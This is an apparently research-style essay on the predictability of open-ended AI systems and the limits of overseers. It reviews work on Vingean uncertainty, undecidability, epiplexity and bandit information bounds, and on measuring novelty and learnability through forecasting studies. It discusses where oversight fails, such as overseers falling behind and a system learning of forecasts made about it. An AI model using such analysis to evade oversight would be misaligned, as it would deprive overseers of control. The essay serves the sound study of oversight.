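*Vingean uncertainty* points out that anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by copying it. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they could predict that it would try to win and would probably succeed. The article then imagines RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that an observer gives to Deep Blue's moves. The observer is equally unsure of either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to an agent that builds its own successor and has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

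Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, makes a stronger claim: nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gives a short proof. A person who could predict all the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter. Like the chess argument, which it repeats, this proof concerns specific actions, and the paper grants that better-than-random statistical analysis remains possible. The proof also requires the system to be smarter than the observer, so it doesn't cover a coin-flip walk, which is open-ended but not smart.

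People often want an AI system's output to be original but still want to predict some of its qualities. In an example from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a client asks a language model for a marketing speech and hopes for original wording, but would still like to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade its audience. Knowing how well a system performs on average may not be enough to predict this. The same paper imagines six self-driving systems that perform equally well on average. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, while the failures of two others follow no simple pattern. For a passenger about to set off into the mountains, knowing which conditions make a system fail is much more useful than knowing its average performance.

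Some harms do depend on the part that nobody can predict. Suppose the coin-flip walk does damage whenever it is more than 10 away from its start. It cannot be that far away at step 10. At step 100 the chance is about 27 per cent, and the chance that it has happened at least once by then is about 54 per cent. If the walk goes on forever, it is certain to happen. The definition also counts the hovering process as open-ended, but with bell-shaped noise the chance of finding that process more than 10 from zero at any given moment is less than one in a billion billion. The definition therefore does not distinguish a process that is dangerous by this standard from one that is practically harmless.

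If an overseer watches every step of the original walk and can stop it, stopping it at 10 prevents all the damage, because no step is longer than 1. In the walk with growing steps, step 100 has length 10, so the walk can jump from 2 to 12 before anyone reacts. If the first harmful artifact does irreversible damage, safety depends on how far a single step can go.

Sheth and colleagues concede that alignment failure does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Harm in general does not follow from them either. Their example of a system that might discover a dangerous virus is persuasive because we know from biology that some of the things such a search could find are dangerous, and nobody has a rule as simple as evenness for excluding them. They may well be right about that system, but their argument needs this fact about viruses as well as the definition.

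The observer can also predict evenness only because it knows how the walk works. Overseers of AI systems may have little more than a record of past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what such a record can establish about an agent that maximises a known measure of success and correctly understands the effects of its actions in training. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its overseers want to use it on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models fit everything the overseers have observed. Under one, the AI expects the first treatment to succeed for 20 per cent of the new patients and the second for 80 per cent. Under the other, it expects 80 and 40 per cent. The two models therefore lead to opposite choices, and no amount of further data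 of the same kind would show which treatment the AI would choose.

Bellot and colleagues also show that overseers can sometimes prove that an agent will not take a particular action in new conditions. This is generally easier when those conditions were already common in the record. An open-ended system is likely to keep moving into conditions that were rare or absent, so such proofs should get harder to find as it runs. The result assumes that overseers can use only the agent's behaviour as evidence, and knowledge of the system's design could narrow the possibilities.

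Knowing a system's design helps an overseer only while the design stays the same. An overseer of POET can be sure that no course will contain water, because none of the numbers that describe the terrain represents water. If POET could rewrite its own description of terrain, the overseer could no longer be sure. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) discusses systems that would extend their own concepts and standards of evaluation, and argues that the mechanism that made them open-ended would also make them hard to constrain. This argument is probably the best support for the view that the problem is structural. But it applies only to systems that change their own rules, and a system can meet the novelty condition without doing so.

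### When people can no longer follow

The learnability requirement seems to help the overseer because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, a system that people can no longer learn from stops being open-ended for them. The earlier definition from Sigaud and colleagues has no such requirement, so a system that nobody could learn from any more could still count as open-ended, as long as its outputs still looked new.

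It is less clear that anyone is safer once a system stops counting as open-ended. When AlphaZero stops being open-ended for an average Go player, it keeps training as before, and an expert may keep learning from it. Hughes and colleagues expect that a superhuman system with a better memory than ours might likewise judge itself open-ended long after people had stopped doing so. They conclude that human observers must take priority when safety is at stake, but this is only a recommendation to the people who build and run the system.

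The best argument for calling learnability a safeguard is that definitions affect what engineers try to build. A laboratory that sets out to make a system open-ended for people has failed by its own standard once people stop learning from it, even if the system keeps producing artifacts. Hughes and colleagues roughly agree, treating keeping human observers informed as part of the minimum specification because a system nobody can follow is less useful and less safe. A laboratory that tested for learnability during the run could notice that its overseers were losing track of the system and pause it.

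A company may not care whether its system counts as open-ended, though. AlphaZero's policies win at Go whether or not anybody learns from them. A system that designed medicines that worked for reasons nobody understood could still make a lot of money, so the company would have an incentive to keep it running even if people could no longer learn from what it produced.

Loss of learnability would also be a poor warning that overseers are falling behind. In the walk with growing steps, more history always helps, so the system stays learnable, yet even an overseer who has seen everything makes larger and larger errors. Learnability could also fail while overseers are coping well, since the condition fails if a single artifact doesn't help to predict some distant later one. For real protection, somebody would have to track how well overseers understand the newest artifacts, make that understanding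 a condition of continuing, and have the power to stop the system when it is lost.

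## Asking whether a more capable observer could predict more

Overseers who are finding a system harder to predict might buy more computers, hire better experts or ask another AI system for help. How much this would improve their predictions depends on why the system is unpredictable. Some questions about its future may be impossible for any computer to answer, while others take more computing time than the overseers have, or depend on facts that nobody has collected. If the system produces new knowledge, predicting its output in detail may mean discovering that knowledge first.

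### Questions that no program can answer

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) argues that open-ended evolution requires undecidability, meaning that no program can answer certain questions about the system. The paper considers deterministic systems and assumes an observer who has a complete description of the rules and the starting state.

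Their basic definition does not mention an observer. A system shows open-ended evolution if, for every time t, its state is more complex at some later time. If complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string, this definition is too easy to satisfy. A program that prints every binary string in order qualifies, because only finitely many strings can be produced by programs below any given length, so it must eventually print a more complex string.

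The printer's complexity also keeps collapsing. Some time after printing a thousand random-looking digits, it prints 1,001 zeros, which a very short program can produce. Strong open-ended evolution limits these collapses. For any state i and any later state j, it requires:

C(i) ≤ C(j) + γ(j)

Here C is complexity and γ is an allowance for drops, which must grow more slowly than complexity itself.

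Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also replace Kolmogorov complexity, which gives its highest scores to random strings. One of their measures, sophistication, splits a short description of an object into a program that captures its structure and an input that supplies the random remainder, then counts only the program. Coarse sophistication, a variant, builds in a tolerance the user would otherwise have to choose. Busy beaver logical depth reflects how long a computer needs to produce the object from a short description. All three give low scores to a string of coin flips.

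Their theorem is about the times when a system is adapted to its environment, which they define as times when a program of at most ε bits could compute the environment from the system's state. Suppose a system is adapted infinitely often, and its states at those times show strong open-ended evolution by these measures. Then no program can list all the adapted times, and any program written to list them will produce only finitely many.

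The proof starts by supposing that such a listing program exists. The program and the number 10,000 are then enough to describe the ten-thousandth adapted time. Infinitely many positions in the list are random numbers, with no description much shorter than their own digits. At those positions, almost all the information about the adapted time comes from the random number, and only the fixed listing program counts as structure, so the time's sophistication stays very low. The state at that time contains almost the same information as the time itself, because either can be computed from the other by running the system. The system would therefore keep returning to unsophisticated states, which strong open-ended evolution rules out.

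An overseer can still find out what such a system will be doing at step one million by running a copy for a million steps, but no program can produce a general list of when the adapted states will occur.

The theorem may also cover fewer systems than it seems to. If the system and its environment are both computable, an overseer can find adapted states by running every program of up to ε bits on each state and noting when one of them outputs the environment. Some of these programs never stop, so the overseer has to run them all in parallel, a few steps at a time, but it eventually finds every adapted time. This procedure lists infinitely many adapted times, which the theorem rules out for strong open-ended evolution, so the full set of adapted times in a computable system can't show strong open-ended evolution. The theorem can apply only to a selection of those times, or to systems that no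 computer can run. The paper's own example is a version of Gregory Chaitin's model of evolution, in which digital organisms name ever larger numbers. No computer can run it, because that would require a solution to the halting problem, a general method for telling whether any given program will stop.

The proof also assumes infinitely many possible states. A real computer has finitely many, so a deterministic program that receives no input must eventually stop or repeat itself, and in principle someone could answer any question about its future by running it until it does. In practice, the overseer is limited by time rather than undecidability, because even a machine with 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

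Other measures of complexity might give a different result. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that their result holds for every adequate measure, but they have not extended it to Charles Bennett's original logical depth, and they acknowledge that an algorithm of Bennett's appears to contradict the conjecture. The definition from Hughes and colleagues does not require complexity to grow, and it includes the coin-flip walk, whose odds anyone can calculate.

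Yampolskiy cites a broader result, Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide for every program whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. But an overseer doesn't need a method that works for every program, because a laboratory can refuse to run programs that its methods can't handle. The laboratory would then miss whatever those programs would have found.

López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, look for a related effect in simulations. A random Boolean network is a set of on-off nodes, each updated by a fixed rule that depends on a few other nodes. The researchers ran 1,000 networks of 100 nodes at each level of connectivity, for a million steps each. Their score is high when a network keeps moving between several repeating cycles and spends a while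 in each. It is zero if the network stays in a single cycle or never repeats.

Ordinary networks scored close to zero. With even wiring, networks that occasionally switched between sets of rules did best when connections were sparse, and networks with context-dependent gates did best when connections were dense. With uneven wiring and irregular updates, the rule-switching networks also fell to nearly zero. López-Díaz and colleagues conclude that "undecidability-adjacent" mechanisms enable sustained novelty.

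This is weak evidence about undecidability itself. An ordinary deterministic network has to settle into one cycle, so its low score is expected, and questions about a network with finitely many states are decidable. López-Díaz and colleagues also tuned each mechanism for its best score before comparing them. They present the score as a sign of one aspect of open-endedness within a limited period, and the experiment is informative about that. Some ways of adding variability produced lasting variety, while random changes to the rules at every step did poorly.

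### Not enough computing time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure information from the point of view of an observer with limited computing time. The observer looks for a program P that assigns probabilities to the data X and runs within a time limit T. The best program is the one that minimises:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term "epiplexity" and the second "time-bounded entropy". Epiplexity measures the structure this observer can extract from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity and a lot of entropy. A string that just repeats 01 has little of either.

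Their clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long string that looks random. Suppose it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. For an observer with unlimited time, the output contains only 256 bits of information, because this observer can try every seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any polynomial-time observer, whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full million bits. The epiplexity is close to a small constant, so a polynomial-time observer learns almost nothing by studying the output. Anyone who has the seed can run the generator and predict every bit. The result depends on such generators existing, which cryptographers assume but nobody has proved.

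Getting the seed can therefore improve an overseer's predictions more than any realistic increase in computing power. Programs like POET normally take their random numbers from a seeded generator. An overseer with the code, the seed and a copy of the machine could reproduce a run exactly, and so predict every course and walker with zero loss. By the definition from Hughes and colleagues, POET would not be open-ended for that overseer, even though it would be for an overseer without the seed.

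To make these predictions in advance, the overseer's copy has to run ahead of the original, so the overseer needs a faster computer or has to delay the original. The approach fails once a system takes in information from outside. An agent that reads the news or runs a chemistry experiment will act on information not in its code or its seed, and the overseer would have to predict that information too.

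It can be hard to tell beforehand whether more computing power will help. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 on-off cells after 48 steps of a simple rule, in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. The models quickly learned to predict the result of rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving slowly on rule 54 as they got more computing power. The three rules are equally short, and a person reading them would have trouble guessing which result belonged to which rule.

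More computing power usually lets an observer find more structure and leaves less that looks random, but Finzi and colleagues found an exception with rule 54. Models with limited computing power learned about recurring patterns that move along the row and collide. With enough computing power, a model that could work through the intermediate steps predicted better by simulating the rule. This took a much simpler program, so the model's epiplexity dropped sharply. Observers without enough computing power to run the simulation may still predict the broad picture. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on automata that seem to have no shortcut for predicting each cell, but become predictable at a coarser level of description.

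The order in which observers receive information also affects how well they can predict it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position first. The first format was easier to predict because the moves determine the final position, but the gap appeared only once the models had enough computing power to learn more than surface patterns. The models also learned more from the second format and became better at judging which side was ahead. An overseer who receives only finished artifacts is in a similar position to the model that starts from the final board. A record of the intermediate steps may make the artifacts much easier to predict without more computing power.

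### Missing information

Finzi and colleagues ran another experiment that separates missing information from a lack of computing power. They ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells, but hid some of the starting cells from the model predicting the result. With h cells hidden, the model's loss eventually settled at h bits. The computing power needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, but adding more could not reduce the loss further, because 2^h starting rows were consistent with the visible cells. An overseer in this position needs access to the hidden cells.

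Sometimes better measurement helps only a little. The biologist John Maynard Smith, in his London Review of Books review of the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Open Universe*, describes Popper's argument that we can't say in general how precisely we need to know the present to predict the future to a given accuracy. Tiny differences at the start can lead to enormous differences later. If errors double at every step, for example, measurements a thousand times more accurate give the overseer only about ten more steps of useful prediction. Finzi and colleagues note that observers of such chaotic systems may still learn how often each kind of state occurs, even if they can't predict which will occur at a given time.

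Because an agent can be novel and learnable without getting better at anything, Zhu and Van Roy base their own definition on missing information.

They work with bandits, simple environments named after slot machines. At each step, an agent chooses an action A and receives a reward. An unknown parameter θ determines how good each action is on average, and its probability distribution represents what the designer doesn't know before the agent starts. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is:

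B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward is at least ρ

I(θ; A) is the mutual information between θ and the agent's action, or how much someone would learn about θ, on average, from being told the action. This bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T steps, has to grow at least in proportion to time.

Only useful information counts, so a finite row of slot machines fails the test even if each machine's fixed payout has infinitely many random decimal places and a single pull reveals infinite information about θ. With infinitely many machines whose average payouts are drawn independently from one distribution, the averaged bit-equivalent can grow, but no faster than the logarithm of T.

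Their example of an open-ended environment is the "insatiable" bandit. It is like an endless row of switches, and the agent can turn on any finite number of them at each step. Each switch's value is drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus noise. Turning on switches without knowing their values loses 1 per switch on average, and only about 16 per cent have a positive value. An agent that knew the first m values and turned on only the positive ones would expect a reward of about 0.083m, so it would need to know about 120 values to expect a reward of 10. Because the row is endless, the agent can always gain more reward by learning about more switches.

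Thompson sampling, a standard method, fails here. It draws a guess about θ from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if the guess were true. With infinitely many untested switches, every guess makes infinitely many of them look good, and the agent can't turn them all on. Zhu and Van Roy fix this by letting the agent consider only the first m switches and raising m over time. They prove that this agent learns in an open-ended way. They also show that rewards needn't be unlimited, because a version of the environment with rewards between 0 and 1 is also open-ended.

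Their definition has a consequence for oversight that they do not draw. When actions come from a finite or countable set, as they do here, mutual information can be written in terms of entropy:

I(θ; A) = H(A) − H(A | θ) ≤ H(A)

H(A) is the entropy of the action, or how uncertain the designer is about it before the agent starts. H(A | θ) is the uncertainty that would remain if the designer knew θ. Because H(A | θ) can't be negative, I(θ; A) can't exceed H(A), and neither can the agent's bit-equivalent, which is at most I(θ; A). If the averaged bit-equivalent keeps growing, the designer's average uncertainty about the agent's actions must grow at least as fast. An agent that keeps improving by learning more about its environment must therefore act in ways its designer could not have predicted in detail.

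In the insatiable bandit, each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information, or about 2.9 bits. Once the agent's expected reward reaches 10, the designer's initial uncertainty about its action is at least about 29 bits, as in a choice among about 485 million equally likely actions. Zhu and Van Roy also show that if an agent may never use more than the first M switches, its bit-equivalent can't exceed M bits. The designer's uncertainty about its actions is then also at most M bits, but the agent can no longer learn in an open-ended way.

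The growing uncertainty belongs to a designer who makes every prediction before the agent starts. An overseer who knows the agent's method and sees its actions and rewards can calculate the probability of each possible next action. With the agent's random seed, the overseer can predict the action exactly. The designer can also predict that rewards will rise. The proof covers only bandit problems, in which actions do not change the environment.

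The inequality shows that definitions without an outside observer can also involve unpredictability. But this definition still depends on the designer's ignorance, because θ is random only from the designer's point of view. If the designer knew θ, the mutual information would be zero for every action and the same environment would no longer count as open-ended. Similarly, AlphaGo is never novel to the Go oracle. The designer could remove the uncertainty by learning the value of every switch beforehand, but the agent was supposed to do that work.

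### Predicting new knowledge

Popper claimed that logic alone prevents us from predicting new knowledge. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he attacked thinkers such as Marx who believed they had found laws governing the future of society. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets out his argument that we cannot predict the course of human history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and we cannot predict by scientific methods how our knowledge will grow. Popper concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics. McDonough's example is Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food.

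The argument depends on the claim that future knowledge is unpredictable. Popper's main reason was that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted it was not a logical proof, and said he had given one elsewhere. He also limited the conclusion to sweeping predictions about the course of history. Economists, for example, can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

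Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's reason is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things we don't know yet, it follows that we don't know them now, but not that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they can't know the right answers to the questions they can't answer, which doesn't prove that the exam contains any such questions. This is a fair objection to a proof from logic alone, but it matters less for open-ended systems, because the novelty condition already guarantees that harder-to-predict artifacts will appear.

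The same article mentions the reply that people can sometimes foresee a discovery in outline, as some people foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build it. An overseer can use such forecasts. For example, knowing that a chemistry system will probably find a cheaper route to some class of explosives is enough to justify precautions, even if nobody can write down the route.

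In *The Open Universe*, Popper also argued that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty, which Maynard Smith thinks is reasonable. An overseer usually wants to predict a different system, though, and a large enough computer might do that by running a copy of it. But anyone who predicts a new proof line by line already has the proof. If an overseer uses one AI system to predict another's discoveries in full, the predicting system makes those discoveries first, and nobody has predicted what it will produce. This may still be an improvement if the predicting system has no access to the outside world, since its output can do less harm before someone checks it.

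Predictions can also change what happens. McDonough argues that Marx undermined his own forecast by publishing it, because capitalists could read about the weaknesses of their system and correct them. An overseer who shares forecasts about an AI system with that system could have the same problem.

The idea of Vingean uncertainty is less pessimistic than Popper's argument, because it allows confident predictions about results, such as that Deep Blue will win. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied how to rely on such predictions. Their agent builds a smarter successor, as in Vinge's Principle, and has to reason about it abstractly. The usual model of a rational agent doesn't capture this, since it assumes the agent can calculate the consequences of every option. They therefore reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors,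 but they conceded that real agents are unlikely to rely on proofs alone.

Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict all the decisions of a smarter system assumes that anyone who can predict the decisions must be as smart as the system. But a person with the system's code, unlimited paper and millions of years could work through the code by hand and predict every decision without understanding any of them. One could reply that the person and the paper together make up a system as smart as the original, but then the proof would leave open the overseer's question of whether they could predict the system with a powerful enough computer.

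Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an observer's surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the system. POET is a counterexample, since its walkers are far less intelligent than the researchers who could not foresee which detours would help the walkers. Yampolskiy himself quotes a passage from Arbital according to which a system less capable than people may be unpredictable because it searches where people have difficulty.

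He includes several objections to the broader claim that nothing about a superintelligent future is predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that its values would largely determine what it did with the matter it reached. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposes using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. These predictions are very general, and Bostrom's would do little to help someone decide whether to let a laboratory system run overnight.

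Nielsen's approach is easier to apply to ordinary systems. Arbital's contributors make a similar point in a passage Yampolskiy quotes. They argue that we know the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. They are much less confident about human psychology, because it is complicated and poorly understood, and people have often found surprising ways to influence each other. By this reasoning, the overseer of a system that designs chemical reactions can rule out more in advance than the overseer of one that writes political advertising, even if the two systems are equally intelligent.

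## Measuring novelty and learnability in practice

To find out whether a system is open-ended for a particular observer, a tester has to estimate the loss ℓ(t,T) for many pairs of times. This procedure is easy to describe but resource-intensive, and the studies below carry out only part of it or use substitutes.

### Filling in the grid

The tester first specifies the artifact, the observer, the loss and the horizon. The tester then runs the system and saves its history at several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the observer uses the history so far to predict the artifacts at all later checkpoints. When those artifacts appear, the tester scores the predictions. The tester repeats this with fresh copies of the system and averages the scores to estimate each expected loss.

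Suppose a system designs batteries, and engineers predict how much energy per kilogram its newest design will store. The table shows invented values for their average errors, in watt-hours per kilogram.

| History seen | Week 20 | Week 30 | Week 40 | Week 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 6 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| 20 weeks | – | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| 30 weeks | – | – | 8 | 15 |
| 40 weeks | – | – | – | 9 |

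The errors rise along every row that has more than one entry, so novelty holds as far as this grid can show. The errors fall down the columns for weeks 30 and 40, but engineers who had seen 30 weeks predicted week 50 worse than engineers who had seen 20. That one rise is enough for learnability to fail. Perhaps the system spent weeks 21 to 30 on a type of battery that it later dropped, and the engineers expected that work to continue.

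The rise from 12 to 15 could also be due to chance. If the difference between the two errors varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10, the average difference over ten runs has a standard error of about 3.2, which is larger than the rise. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise of 3 at the 5 per cent significance level, the tester needs about 90 runs. Detecting a true fall of 1, like the fall from 9 to 8 in the week 40 column, would take about 780.

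The small grid has six neighbouring pairs to compare in its columns, and a grid with 20 rows and 20 columns has 190. With that many comparisons, some estimates will rise by chance even if the system is learnable. In practice, a tester can't confirm the strict condition and has to use a weaker one, such as no rise larger than a threshold chosen beforehand.

Many interesting systems are too expensive to run 90 times. Asking more engineers about a single run doesn't solve this, because one lucky discovery would surprise all of them. The tester could instead average the errors over neighbouring artifacts, but neighbouring artifacts tend to resemble each other. If the errors on 20 of them have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they contain about as much information as two independent errors.

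### Choosing an observer

Hughes and colleagues suggest three observers that testers could use already: people, language models, and a statistical model that updates as artifacts arrive.

People are the natural choice if people are going to oversee the system, but nobody can reset them, so every run needs new people. One group can fill in the whole grid for a single run by recording all its forecasts at each checkpoint before reading on, but it would start a second run already knowing the first. People are also slow. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), groups of five experts predicted which of two research ideas would work better, and each prediction took a group more than 45 minutes of combined time. At that rate, the ten entries in the battery grid would take at least 7.5 hours of expert time per run, or 675 hours for 90 runs.

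Asking people how novel the artifacts seem is useful and quicker than scoring their predictions, but it measures something different, and only scored predictions give a loss. When five raters in *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) judged the novelty of images for posters, their average rating had a reliability of only 0.61, where 1 would be perfect. This implies a reliability of about 0.24 for a single rater. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) adds that how well people feel they can predict a system can differ from how well they actually predict it, much as students can misjudge how much they have learned.

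A language model can start from the same state for every entry in the grid, and it can read artifacts such as papers and programs that are hard to reduce to numbers. *OMNI* uses a language model as a judge to help choose tasks for an agent to practise. In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 boring variations, such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks. Their method favours tasks on which the agent's success rate has recently changed. It then asks GPT-3 which of them people would find interesting, and multiplies the chance of choosing a boring one by 0.001. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained on random tasks or on tasks chosen only by changes in success rate.

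GPT-3's judgements were clearly useful, although the boring tasks were easy to spot because the researchers had made them by changing a number. The model only labelled tasks as interesting or boring, however, and to fill in a grid it would have to predict later artifacts.

Anyone can inspect a statistical learner, rerun it and get the same answer. It also uses only the history it receives, whereas a language model's training data may include the answers. However, a statistical learner can miss what an artifact means. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 2,653 records of machine-learning experiments. The observers predicted how much each proposed change would improve a system, and were scored on how well their predictions ranked the changes, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relationship. When both had records of past experiments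 on one system, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.90 on that system and a method that averages the most similar past cases scored 0.78.

The gap was much wider when the records came from other systems. On a small language model called Nanochat, Opus 5 scored 0.71 and the similarity method scored −0.17. Nanochat already used a training algorithm called Muon, and the similarity method predicted that a variant of Muon would help because similar changes had mostly helped in other systems. The variant made Nanochat worse by 0.036 bits per byte, close to the 0.035 that Opus 5 had predicted without seeing any records. A tester who used only the similarity method would have greatly underestimated how predictable this research was.

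### Scores used in place of the loss

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, score a simulation by how much each new image of it differs from all the earlier ones. A vision-language model called CLIP turns the image at time T into a list of numbers, z(T), so that images with similar content get similar lists. The score is:

score = E_T [ max over T′ < T of ⟨z(T), z(T′)⟩ ]

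The angle brackets measure the similarity of two images, the maximum selects the most similar earlier image, and E_T averages over the run. A lower score means more novelty. If the newest image has similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to three earlier ones, it contributes 0.9 to the average. An image that closely resembles any earlier image is therefore scored as having little novelty, even if it differs from all the others.

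Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 "Life-like" cellular automata, which are grids of on-off cells where each cell's next state depends on its current state and its number of live neighbours. The best-scoring automata kept producing patterns that neither settled down nor exploded. Conway's Game of Life, famous for producing rich behaviour from simple rules, came in the top 5 per cent. This is encouraging, but the top 5 per cent includes about 13,000 automata. In a related search for variety among simulations, Kumar and colleagues replaced CLIP with another vision model and then with raw pixels. Searches with either vision model found variety that looked more meaningful to people than the search with pixels did.

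The score doesn't use an observer's predictions, so a simulation whose images changed steadily in one direction could score well even if anyone could extrapolate the change perfectly. The score also leaves out learnability.

The argument that *ROTATE* is open-ended uses a real loss, the learning agent's regret, but nobody filled in a grid. The researchers argued for novelty without measuring it. For learnability, they cite measurements showing that the agent's average score with a fixed set of unfamiliar partners rises during training. A higher score with any one partner means lower regret, but the average can rise while the agent gets worse with some partners. These partners also come from a separate test set and are not the ones the method goes on to generate. A full grid would take fairly little effort, because the observers and artifacts are both programs that the researchers can save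 and pair in any combination.

The estimate that AdA's novelty levels off after about a month is also not based on a measured grid. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person trying to predict which abilities each saved version of the agent will show, but they report no predictions. A tester could look for such a plateau more easily with an image model. In one simulation, Kumar and colleagues tracked how quickly CLIP's description of the image was changing, and the speed levelled off just when the simulation began to look static.

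### Forecasting research results

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test how well experts or language models predict research results. They come closer to measuring ℓ(t,T), because they score the predictions of a stated observer.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) used language models to propose 288 changes to programs for eight small machine-learning tasks. Five models predicted the new score for each of the 269 usable changes. Each model received the current program, its score and the proposed change, so its prediction error is roughly the one-step-ahead loss of an updating overseer.

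The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 per cent of the changes. It was worse at predicting by how much, and the outcomes explained only about half of the variation in its predictions. All five models underestimated large changes in score. The results also depended heavily on the observer. In a task about requests for free pizza, one change to a program improved its score by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of 2.96, while Kimi K3 had predicted a fall of 0.54.

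These predictors already knew what the change was, so their task was easier than an overseer's might be. Someone who had to predict both what the system would propose next and how it would turn out would do worse. An overseer can make the task easier by requiring the system to submit its plans before carrying them out.

Wang and colleagues tested Opus 5 with no records of past experiments and with many. Across five research settings, the records raised its average ranking score from 0.506 to 0.774. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the score only from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.892. So in this kind of research, an overseer who wants better predictions should probably spend money on good records before buying more computing power. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative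 Idea Evaluation* (2026), training on past results raised a small model's accuracy at picking the better of two ideas from 20 to 77 per cent. The starting score was below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer properly.

Research in the natural sciences looks less predictable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models answered 14 to 26 per cent correctly and human experts about 20 per cent. Giving the models background knowledge chosen by experts raised their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. But the experts knew which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the results they considered least predictable to about 80 per cent on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed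 near 20 per cent however predictable they rated the results. An average loss does not show this difference, which matters for oversight because an overseer who knows which forecasts to trust can rely on those and take precautions about the rest.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models about 4,760 scientific advances. No model was right more than 53 per cent of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date, while always answering "no" would have scored 57 per cent. The models did better at choosing which of four methods would succeed, with GPT-5.4 scoring 79 per cent. All six tended to expect advances later than they came, with median errors from four months to more than two years.

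The researchers also gave people the same evidence they had given GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI. People answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5 per cent correctly. Some people may have partly remembered the results, although the researchers told them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

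Bansal and colleagues did not test whether records of past results help. In the other studies, past results or background knowledge improved predictions on average, with gains ranging from a few points to much larger, as expected if the research is learnable. None of the studies tests novelty, because none follows one system long enough to show whether a frozen observer's errors keep reaching new highs. Most of the research was also done by humans, and it may be more or less predictable than the output of an AI system running on its own.

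### How measurements go wrong

A tester who chooses the loss after seeing the results can sometimes conclude either that extra history helps prediction or that it hurts. When Wang and colleagues added records from other systems to the history they gave Opus 5, its ranking score for one language model improved from 0.72 to 0.78, but its average error rose from 0.0079 to 0.0086 bits per byte. They report both measures. If a tester reports only one loss and did not publish that choice beforehand, readers should ask what happens with another.

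Noise can look like novelty, especially if it grows during a run. In *TerraLingua*, communities of language-model agents produced novel artifacts at a higher rate in two experimental conditions than in the standard one, but those artifacts scored lower on a combined measure of complexity (0.63 and 0.60, against 0.68). Based on these results and on how much artifacts built on earlier ones, *TerraLingua* concludes that the extra novelty came from noisier writing and not from a developing culture.

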